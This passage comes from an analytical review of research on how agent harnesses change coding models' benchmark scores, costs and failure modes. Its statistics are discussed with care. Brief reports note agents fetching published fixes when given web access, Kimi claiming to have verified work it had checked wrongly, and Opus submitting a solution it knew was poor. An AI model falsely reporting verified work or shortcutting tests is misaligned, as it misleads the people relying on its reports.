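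*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code and Codex. In 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code passed 53% without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. The experiment was small enough to have missed even a fairly large effect. The paper's account of the failures is more useful. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that only tried again after a failure. No description of the project would have given the agent the design judgement it needed.

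On one of Khatri's three projects, a file did save time. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

Loading instructions only when the agent needs them should reduce the distraction. In Hu and colleagues' version, the model sees a short catalogue of skills, such as diagnosing a failed build or testing unusual inputs, and calls a tool to load the full text of one. DeepSeek gained more from this than Qwen. Khatri also tried on-demand files, which cut the slow test runs further, to 1.7 per task, but did not raise the success rate. The approach depends on the model recognising when it needs a file, and an agent that misunderstands its task may never open the right one.

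### Written plans

A plan in a harness is usually a to-do list that the model updates through a tool. Hu and colleagues' list holds up to ten items, with at most one marked as in progress, and the harness reminds the model to update it if several rounds pass without a change. The harness adds the current list to each input to the model, so the plan doesn't get buried in old messages.

Planning did little for the two models on ProgramBench. Fan and colleagues saw a large effect only in their smallest model, whose success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of its runs that ended without editing a file fell from 69% to 28%. For the largest Nemotron and for Mistral, planning cut the cost by about 30% and lowered success by 2.0 and 0.4 points, respectively. These models mostly skipped checks after an edit, so the plan apparently helped them stop.

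### Subagents

In Hu and colleagues' harness, a subagent starts with an empty history and a limited set of tools, works in the same folder as the main agent and returns a short report. The subagent's false starts stay out of the main agent's history, but the main agent has to explain the job well enough at the start and then rely on the report to know what happened.

The study tried two kinds of subagent. The general subagents followed the usual stages of development: analysing requirements, designing the structure, writing code, writing tests and repairing faults. DeepSeek made 83% more tool calls with them, but its score fell. Building software involves many small decisions that depend on each other. If a subagent writes a design document without knowing those decisions, the main agent then has to reconcile that document with the code.

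The task-specific subagents had narrower jobs. One studied how the original program behaved, another ran the original and the copy on the same inputs and compared the outputs, and a third reviewed the finished work. They produced the largest gain of any single part of the harness, and DeepSeek used less input text with them than in the bare harness.

These jobs suit ProgramBench unusually well, though, because the original program is available throughout, and comparing outputs with it is close to having a verifier. Few real projects come with a perfect working example of the answer. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of delegation from the benefit of the instructions. The main agent might have gained as much without subagents if it had received the same advice to compare outputs systematically.

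### Parts in combination

The full harness, which Hu and colleagues call NanoHarness, achieved about four fifths of the improvement that Claude Code gave the same models. Their clearest example is a task to rebuild jq, a command-line program that searches and transforms structured data. In the bare harness, the agent ran the original program 133 times, mostly to check small details, and had too little of its budget left to build the main functions. Its copy passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests (25%). In the full harness, the agent ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 4,425 tests (68%).

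The opposite happened with calcurse, a calendar program. In the bare harness, the agent tried the original three times, assumed it understood the program and started writing, and its version passed 62% of the tests. In the full harness, it tried the original 45 times and its version passed 75%. So the full harness seems to have improved how the agent divided its effort, rather than just making it explore more. But these are two selected cases out of 200, and both compare the bare harness with the full one, so they can't show which part of the harness was responsible.

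The gains from individual parts can't simply be added together. Tested separately, file tools and task-specific subagents raised Qwen's score by a combined 10.48 points, but the full harness raised it by only 7.37, 1.46 more than the subagents alone. Some of the parts probably fix the same mistakes. The full harness also included compaction and general subagents, which each lowered the score when tested alone. It might do better without them, or they might be harmless when combined with other parts. For instance, runs with only compaction added were much shorter than runs in the bare harness, but runs in the full harness were longer. Hu and colleagues tested eight of the 64 possible combinations of the six parts.

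A part's measured value also depends on whether researchers add it or remove it. Suppose a plan and a reviewing subagent would each catch the same forgotten requirement, and that catching it is worth 5 points. Adding either one to a bare harness raises the score by 5 points, but removing either one from a full harness leaves the score unchanged, because the other still catches the requirement. Hu and colleagues added parts to a bare harness, whereas Fan and colleagues removed plans and file tools from a full one, so their figures would differ somewhat even on identical tasks.

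Hu and colleagues give only one score for each combination, so some differences may also be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points, about as much as the largest gain from a single part here. Scores on ProgramBench may vary less because a program can earn partial credit. The large gains and losses also went in the same direction in both models, which is some reassurance that they weren't due to chance. The 1.46-point difference between Qwen's full harness and its task-specific subagents is much less certain.

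## Controlled comparisons of harnesses on the same model

People who choose a coding agent choose a complete harness, so many researchers compare complete harnesses instead of single parts. They keep the model and tasks the same, run the model in each of two harnesses, and attribute the difference in score to the harness. Such a comparison can't show how much either harness adds over a plain chat window, or what a better one might achieve.

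Most of these studies lack a control in which researchers rerun the same model in the same harness. They need this rerun to know whether swapping the harness had any effect, because models choose their words partly at random, and an agent that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. If swapping the harness changes the score by 4 points and a rerun changes it by 3, the harness may have made no difference.

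### A swap against a rerun

Liu and Han designed their October 2026 study around this control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, and blocked the network because agents with web access often fetched the published fix. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted about 445 others. Every model had at least one rerun.

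No harness was consistently the best. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two models, and two harnesses tied for first with the seventh. On the larger set, each pair of harnesses was compared on each of four models, which gives twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

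Liu and Han also counted "flips", which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard tasks, a harness swap typically flipped 13% of outcomes, and so did a rerun. Changing the model flipped 26%.

If a harness is better at certain tasks, it should win those tasks again when the test is repeated. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models, using the tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both runs. The same harness won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

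One of their results shows how a single run can suggest a harness effect that repeated runs don't support. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

The study can't rule out small advantages. A test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a difference of 5 points about four times in five with 445 tasks. This design would probably miss a 2-point gain on any single model, although a harness that added 2 points to every model would be worth having.

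### Pairings that go wrong

Some pairings of model and harness did much worse than others. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. The likely cause is the limit on the length of one reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, all but one failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated 73 affected tasks twice, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation, but the gain could still be chance (p = 0.076).

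OpenCode also did unusually well with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs. In mini-SWE-agent it passed 21 and 20, so OpenCode led by 14 percentage points. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart, so the advantage did not carry over to other tasks from the same benchmark.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. It covers 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Five models each ran in four harnesses: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI (a lean harness with four tools) and a coding agent the researchers assembled from the openJiuwen framework. Claude and GPT also ran in their makers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each combination solved.

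| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Maker's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | not tested |

Claude solved almost twice as many tasks in OpenHands as in PI, while GPT did best in PI. To find out why, Li and colleagues read pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses. Agents usually responded sensibly when they learned that something had failed, and the difference in results often came from whether the harness reported the failure.

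PI's command line has no default time limit, so the model can be left waiting on a command that never finishes. On two benchmarks, 34 PI runs ended this way. In one task, Kimi had to move some text in an image and wrote a script for the image editor GIMP that did not close the program. In PI, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline and the task failed. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes, and Kimi worked out the cause, found that the image had already been saved, checked it and passed. GPT was less affected because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI.

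OpenHands has the opposite problem. It stops a run when the agent keeps repeating a failing action, which saves money on runs that would fail anyway. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept calling the file editor without supplying the text to write. In one of those 48, Kimi had finished its design but made the same faulty call four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it wrote any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

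PI also ends a run when the model hits the limit on reply length, much as OpenCode did with Qwen. openJiuwen instead prompts the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way scored above zero. Some of PI's failures had little to do with how it runs an agent. Connection errors with the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and the study counts these as failures.

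An engineer could fix most of these faults quickly, for example by adding a default time limit. They are elicitation gaps, because the harness kept the model from using ability it already had, but fixing them brings only a one-time gain. They also can't fully explain Claude's result, because the count of 34 hung runs covers all the models and a second benchmark.

A simple reminder did much less. openJiuwen prompts the model to check every requirement again before it finishes, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs. Kimi failed 45 of the 63 tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of those failures it ended by reporting that it had verified everything. In one, it had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 40 of its output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no difference and reported success. The extra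 check used the same faulty comparison.

### How much of a gap is chance

Li and colleagues counted one run for each task and did not measure how much a rerun would vary. Sampling error gives a rough check on their results. If two independent runs pass shares p₁ and p₂ of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

Claude's shares are 36/63 = 0.571 in OpenHands and 19/63 = 0.302 in PI. The standard error is √[(0.245 + 0.211)/63] = 0.085, or about 5.4 tasks. The gap of 17 tasks is 3.2 standard errors, which would occur by chance in about one in 650 comparisons. The table has 38 pairs of harnesses with the same model, so the probability of at least one gap this large by chance is at most about 6%.

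Claude scored 36 in OpenHands, compared with 31 for Claude in Claude Code and 31 for GPT in OpenHands. These gaps are much weaker evidence. Each is 5 tasks with a standard error of 5.6, or only 0.9 standard errors, so either could easily be luck. GPT's rise from 31 in OpenHands to 38 in PI is 1.3 standard errors, which is not convincing on its own either.

This weakens one of the study's main claims, that the ranking of models reverses between harnesses. GPT's lead of 19 tasks over Claude in PI is 3.6 standard errors, but Claude's small lead in OpenHands could be due to chance. Still, the harness almost certainly affected how far apart the models appeared, because the gap between them changed by 24 tasks, or about 3.1 standard errors, between OpenHands and PI.

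The formula is too cautious in one respect, because it treats the two runs as independent. Both runs attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard in one harness is usually hard in the other. Counting the tasks whose outcome changed takes this into account. If Claude's total fell by 17, at least 17 of the 63 tasks (27%) changed outcome, about twice the 13% that Liu and Han saw in reruns. However, their reruns used other models and tasks. A second run of Claude in PI would be better evidence than either calculation.

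### Makers' own harnesses against simple ones

AI companies develop their harnesses alongside their models, so people often assume that Claude works best in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. METR tested this in February 2026 because readers doubted results from its own simpler harnesses. METR measures a model's time horizon, roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Of its two harnesses, ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts and reads the result. Triframe has several model runs propose and rate possible actions, then carries out the best one.

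Neither company's harness was clearly better than the one it was compared with. METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in only 50.7% of the resamples, whereas a clearly better harness would have won in nearly all of them. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been somewhat worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code might need a larger text budget, but quadrupling it barely changed the result.

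METR's tests might underestimate Claude Code and Codex. People normally use both interactively, and a harness designed for that may pause where a person would step in. In METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A person watching might have caught that, and an experiment without people can't measure this benefit.

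*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reached a similar result on 80 tasks that were either private or newer than the models' documented training data. Each model attempted every task twice in its maker's harness and twice in deepagents, a neutral one. Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in its maker's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% and 54.4%. The uncertainty is several points either way, so this doesn't show that the harnesses are equal. The neutral harness was slower, and with Opus it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one run in the maker's harness. In 11 of those 32, the agent had already produced a working fix.

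In other studies, harnesses built by the model's maker have a mixed record. Li and colleagues found that Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but GPT never scored highest with Codex. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher with Claude Code on the larger set, again not a significant difference. On the 45 hard tasks, the model passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

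A model maker's own harness may help more with consistency than with peak ability. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 AI research tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours each, with scores from 0 to 1. Three models ran three times per task in each of the available harnesses. The choice of harness barely affected the best of three runs, changing the score by at most 0.035 for any model. But the average run of Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.055 higher in Kimi's own harness than in Claude Code. That gain matters to someone who can run an agent only once, even if the model's best runs are no better.

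### What the harness changes in cost

Harnesses can differ much more in cost than in score. In Liu and Han's comparison, the most expensive harness cost only about 8% more per task than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

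Much of the cost comes from text that the harness resends at every step, so long instructions are expensive. But short instructions don't guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most text of the three harnesses despite its short instructions. It took 141 steps per task, against 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step.

In Li and colleagues' tests, higher cost went with worse results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 each and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 each. DeepSeek Harness called the model more than four times as often as PI did.

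*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way with both models. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

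The factor of 40 is probably too high. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reportedly used about 28,000 tokens per solved task. It solved about half the tasks and averaged 18 turns on each, or only about 750 tokens per turn. That is hard to believe for an agent that resends its instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev used the totals each harness reported, and list differences in counting among the possible causes of the gap. Token counts also don't translate directly into money, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored.

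Arjmandi made a counting error of this kind and corrected it. Some harnesses include stored text in their input totals and others report it separately. The original software counted it twice for the neutral harness, so a run with 1,000 input tokens could appear to have 1,950. In the first version of the paper, the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the maker's harness for Opus and 1.8 times as much for GPT. The corrected figures are 1.3 to 1.6 times for Opus and 1.2 times for GPT. The Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage record.

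### Questions, professional tasks and banking rules

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found one of the largest differences between harnesses outside coding. GAIA is a set of general questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three harnesses: a plain ReAct loop, one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and one that wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with separate roles. GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart.

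The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts that failed because of a technical fault at Anthropic. If those attempts are counted as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so excluding the affected attempts may have removed some of the harder questions.

The harnesses also had different tools. The plain loop used a browser that it had to operate page by page, while the two structured harnesses shared a search function and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the plain loop therefore measure the combined effect of the tools and the organisation of the work. The two structured harnesses raised Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. This suggests that the tools may account for much of the gain, although both harnesses also planned ahead.

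*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on 152 tasks from professional work, such as deciding which of two readers had marked a chest X-ray correctly. GPT-5.5 fully solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks, depending on which of five harnesses it used, and Opus 4.7 between 13.2% and 20.4% across three. Fourteen models run in the same harness solved between 4.3% and 21.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that scores vary about three times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness.

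That ratio depends on which models and harnesses they compared. The fourteen models include some weak ones, while the harnesses are mostly mature products. Their results also show that the gain from a new model can depend heavily on the harness. In OpenClaw, moving from GPT-5.4 to its successor GPT-5.5 raised the score by 0.6 points, from 20.5% to 21.1%. In Codex, the same upgrade raised it by 16.8 points, from 7.2% to 24.0%.

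Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenClaw raised its score by 13.3 points, which is most of the gain that the new model brought in Codex. No other harness gain in these studies comes as close to matching the gain from a new model generation. But GPT-5.4 scored so low in Codex that the two may be another broken pairing, and most of the combinations ran only once.

The effect was smaller in a simulated bank. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether four models followed rules on matters such as refunds, loan withdrawals and suspicious transfers. Each model handled 156 cases in five harnesses. Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses. But for Qwen3.8-flash-next, it was 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's rules and 93.6% when it had all the rules and a reviewer. For another model, the harness made no detectable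 difference. The difference in effect between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The same model acted as reviewer, checking each action and message before the harness let it through. This review reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% and did not make the agent refuse more legitimate requests. It also required about 1.8 times as much input text.

No harness fixed the errors on rules that depend on dates, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days. About a third of the loan cases went wrong in almost every harness. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way. Huyut concludes that a harness can't change whether the model can count. But every harness left the date arithmetic to the model, and a small program could do it perfectly. These cases may therefore show an elicitation gap that none of the five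 harnesses addressed.

### Why some gaps are large and others small

Some large score gaps depend on how well researchers connected a harness to a benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes a comparison called Claw-SWE-Bench in which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4 points). Each harness needs an adapter, software that gives it the task and collects its answer. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that comparison scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A user who installs the product normally would never have this problem, so such a gap is weak evidence of how good the harness is.

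The effect of a harness also depends on the type of task. Arjmandi's near-zero average for Opus 4.8 conceals large differences in opposite directions. The maker's harness was 9.0 points behind on tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points ahead on programming-contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. Results also varied by task across two other studies. Hu and colleagues' full harness scored 6 to 7 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on writing whole programs, while Liu and Han found little difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on bug fixes.

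A specialist harness can add more than a general one. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Opus 4.5 on data that show where genes are active in a tissue. The model scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a specialist harness. The improvement was greatest on tasks that take many programming steps, such as sorting cells into groups. Sun and colleagues examined Claude Code's failures on professional tasks and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, mainly for lack of specialist knowledge. A harness that supplies such knowledge may help where a better general-purpose one would not.

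A model's strength does not reliably predict how much the harness affects its performance. According to Li and colleagues, *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison across many tasks and models, found that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. Starace predicted the same on GAIA, but on the harder questions Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structure.

Single runs add noise to all of these comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that harness effects often exceed the 2 to 4 points that papers report as progress between models. It cites differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han's reruns support only half of this argument, because a 3-point gap may well be meaningless whether it is between two models or two harnesses.

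A gain measured on one set of tasks may not carry over to others. In *Beyond Final Scores*, a model automatically improved a harness over four rounds, using three tasks in which agents had to make software run faster. Average scores on those tasks rose by 0.12. On other tasks of the same kind, the gain was 0.06 with the same model and 0.03 with a different one. Unrelated types of task showed no clear gain.

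## What leaderboard data say about harnesses and models

Controlled comparisons cover only a few models and harnesses at a time. Public leaderboards hold far more scores, but teams usually submit results for agents they built themselves, so both the model and the harness often differ between entries. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists more than twenty harnesses that people had used to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the GAIA questions, many identified only by a name such as "csy_v0.2". If one of these agents beats an agent built on GPT-4.1, it may have a better model or a better harness, or its team may have spent more on each question.

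Teams can tune their agents to the benchmark and submit only their best results, so submitted scores can't show how much a harness typically adds. A high score still shows that the model has the ability, provided the agent didn't cheat.

Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run at least four of their chosen models in the same harness, so they ran the tests themselves. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) began with 21,730 task attempts by nine models, costing about $40,000 in total, and it records each entry's cost as well as its accuracy. On most benchmarks they used a specialist harness that other researchers had written for that kind of task. On several they also used their own general harness, which has web search, a command line and a file editor. The model acts in it by writing Python code.

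### A hundredfold saving

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), analysed HAL's results for 18 models. For each benchmark, they compared the best accuracy each harness achieved at each level of spending. In the strongest cases, a specialist harness matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would be worth two years of progress in models.

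However, each line can pass through different models, so the comparison may change the model along with the harness. For example, on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.8% in the specialist harness for $0.19, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.8% in the general harness for $41.22, or 217 times as much. Claude cost $7.12 in the specialist harness, so changing the harness accounts for a factor of about 6, and changing from Claude to the much cheaper Gemini accounts for a further factor of about 37.

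Comparing each model only with itself avoids this problem. The table makes this comparison using Kapoor and colleagues' results for the four benchmarks that have at least seven such pairs, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Change in accuracy with the specialist harness, in points | Specialist more accurate | Specialist cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
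| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing 45 scientific papers) | 14 | −13 to +16 | 12 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 software issues) | 13 | −6 to +48 | 12 | 4 |
| GAIA (165 general questions) | 9 | −28 to +27 | 3 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench (102 data-analysis tasks) | 7 | +6 to +24 | 7 | 7 |

ScienceAgentBench was the only one of the four benchmarks where the specialist harness was consistently both more accurate and cheaper. With the same model, it cost between 1/27 and 1/3 as much as the general harness. By Gundlach and colleagues' conversion, that saving equals roughly 5 to 17 months of falling prices. The specialist harness's full value may be higher, since it was also more accurate. On the other three benchmarks, it usually cost more than the general one.

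The cost differences were also large on SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, where one harness was 12 to 66 times cheaper than the other with the same model. The cheaper harness saved money by leaving out the tools that the other provides and only prompting the model for a solution. The best score in either harness was 9.2%, or six problems, so these results are weak evidence of which harness is more accurate.

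On GAIA, a change of harness can affect models very differently. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that any two models had a 58% chance of keeping the same order in both harnesses, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of this could be due to faulty runs. The 27-point gain in the table is for Claude Opus 4, which scored 30.3% in the general harness. With extended reasoning, it scored 64.8% in that harness, although extra reasoning did not raise accuracy in 21 of Kapoor and colleagues' 36 comparisons.

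### What the regression measures

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from harnesses and how much from models. They used a regression, which fits a formula to predict the scores. With only the benchmark and the cost as inputs, the formula explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519, which includes a penalty for each extra term). Adding the name of the harness improved the predictions more than adding the name of the model.

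This finding concerns accuracy at a given cost, and cost already reflects a lot about the model. Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash per input token, and stronger models are often more expensive. The formula therefore already captures part of the difference between models before the model's identity is added. Cost also depends on the harness, but in most of the same-model pairs it differed by less than a factor of 6.

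The formula also favours harnesses over models, because most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark. It can fit each of those harnesses to its own benchmark, but it gives each model a single adjustment for all benchmarks. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at browsing, that adjustment falls somewhere in between, and the formula counts the rest as unexplained.

The scale adds to the problem. Gundlach and colleagues converted each accuracy p into ln[p/(1 − p)], called the logit, because going from 94% to 95% is often harder than gaining a point in the middle of the range. But the logit also stretches differences near zero. On a 50-task benchmark, solving three tasks instead of one (6% instead of 2%) raises the logit by 1.14, slightly more than solving 36 instead of 23 (72% instead of 46%). Most scores this low on SWE-bench Verified Mini come from the general harness, so a few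 near-total failures can make harnesses look very important.

The regression shows that knowing the harness helps predict HAL's results, but it can't establish that harnesses generally matter more than models. Gundlach and colleagues describe their analysis as a first pass and note that many of their results depend on the general harness they used as a baseline.

### Sonnet 4.5 at 68% and 34%

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) cites HAL among its evidence that harnesses often matter more than models. Its examples include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 68% of the software issues in a specialist harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's general harness. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general harness.

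Chance can't plausibly explain the gap for Sonnet, which solved 34 of the 50 tasks with SWE-Agent and 17 with the general harness. That gap is 34 percentage points, or 3.6 times the standard error of 9.4 points, calculated with the formula used earlier for Claude's results on Terminal-Bench. But the SWE-Agent run cost $506, or about $15 per solved task, while the general run cost $128, or about $7.50 per solved task, according to HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. The SWE-Agent figures are somewhat too high because HAL counts stored text at full price, while providers bill it at a discount.

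HAL ran nearly all of these entries only once because repeating them would have cost too much. The page shows two runs for only two entries. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24% both times, but Opus 4.1 scored 54% in one and 68% in the other. The higher-scoring run cost about half as much, so something other than chance may have changed. Liu and Han's reruns show why a single run can mislead, and HAL's records contain a larger discrepancy. On a set of 307 competitive programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues report 30.9% for o4-mini at its low reasoning setting, while Princeton University's *HAL* site now lists 53.1% for the same model, setting and harness.

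Several of the largest gaps come from combinations of model and harness that hardly worked. In the general harness, o3 solved none of the 50 software issues, at a cost of $586, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at its high reasoning setting solved one each. Yet GPT-4.1 and o4-mini answered about half of the GAIA questions correctly in that harness. They could evidently operate it, so they probably failed because of a problem specific to the software tasks. If so, a gap of 48 points measures how badly one combination failed, and fixing the fault might remove most of the gap.

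On HAL's page, models' scores within SWE-Agent ranged from 0% to 72%. Even without DeepSeek R1, which solved nothing, they ranged from 24% to 72%, a spread as wide as the largest gap between harnesses. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who write that the gaps between harnesses are much larger than the spread between models within either harness.

### Weak and specialised harnesses

Specialist harnesses often beat HAL's general one, but CORE-Bench results suggest that this is because the general harness was weak, rather than because specialisation brings large gains. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% on the benchmark in Claude Code, a general-purpose product that Anthropic did not build for reproducing papers. With a larger reasoning budget, the same model scored 44.4% in the benchmark's own specialist harness and 28.9% in HAL's general one, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Sonnet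 4.5 High (September 2025)*.

Princeton University declared CORE-Bench solved after Opus 4.5 reached 77.8% in an updated harness based on Claude Code. Grading the answers by hand raised the score to 95.5%. The automatic grader had lowered the score by nearly 18 points, which is more than most harness effects on this benchmark.

Specialist harnesses can also be too closely fitted to their benchmark. For TAU-bench, which tests agents on airline customer service, Kapoor and colleagues used a specialist harness from the benchmark's official code. The harness gave the model worked examples that included actual test tasks. They discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and then discarded the results. Even without leaked answers, instructions written for one kind of task may be useless for others. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as a possible weakness of their results, and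 it can't be tested with HAL's data because most specialist harnesses ran on only one benchmark.

### Comparing models that are already similar

Zhang and colleagues also collected score gaps from other leaderboards, research papers and company reports. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a shared harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. That 9.5-point gain is almost twice the 4.9-point spread between the six models. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in a harness from its maker, xAI. Changes to the prompt and checks raised another score, on Terminal-Bench, from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model.

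A collection like this overstates the typical gain, because companies have little reason to publish harness changes that made no difference. The result also depends on which models are included, as Sun and colleagues' ratio does, and six models from the top of a leaderboard will usually have similar scores.

Zhang and colleagues also used closely matched models in their own experiment, choosing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no compaction, retries or checks, the improved one added compaction and retries, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Scores were 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, while models using the same harness differed by at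 most 5 points. On average, the variance from harnesses was 7.8 times the variance from models.

That ratio is largely due to the choice of similar models and deliberately different harnesses. The experiment gives better evidence that its full harness helped, since each pair of reruns agreed to within one point. That agreement is surprisingly close, though, because the totals would typically differ by about 2 points even if only 5 of 100 tasks changed outcome between two runs.

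Even the full harness may have been poor. The models scored between 60.5% and 65.5% with it, while Nvidia's largest Nemotron-3 scored 69.4% on the complete benchmark with just a command line in tests by Fan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues limited each run to 50 steps and each reply to 4,096 tokens, which could have stopped the models from completing work they would otherwise have finished. If so, part of the gain came from coping with tight limits that many users would never face.

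### Why these effects exceed most controlled ones

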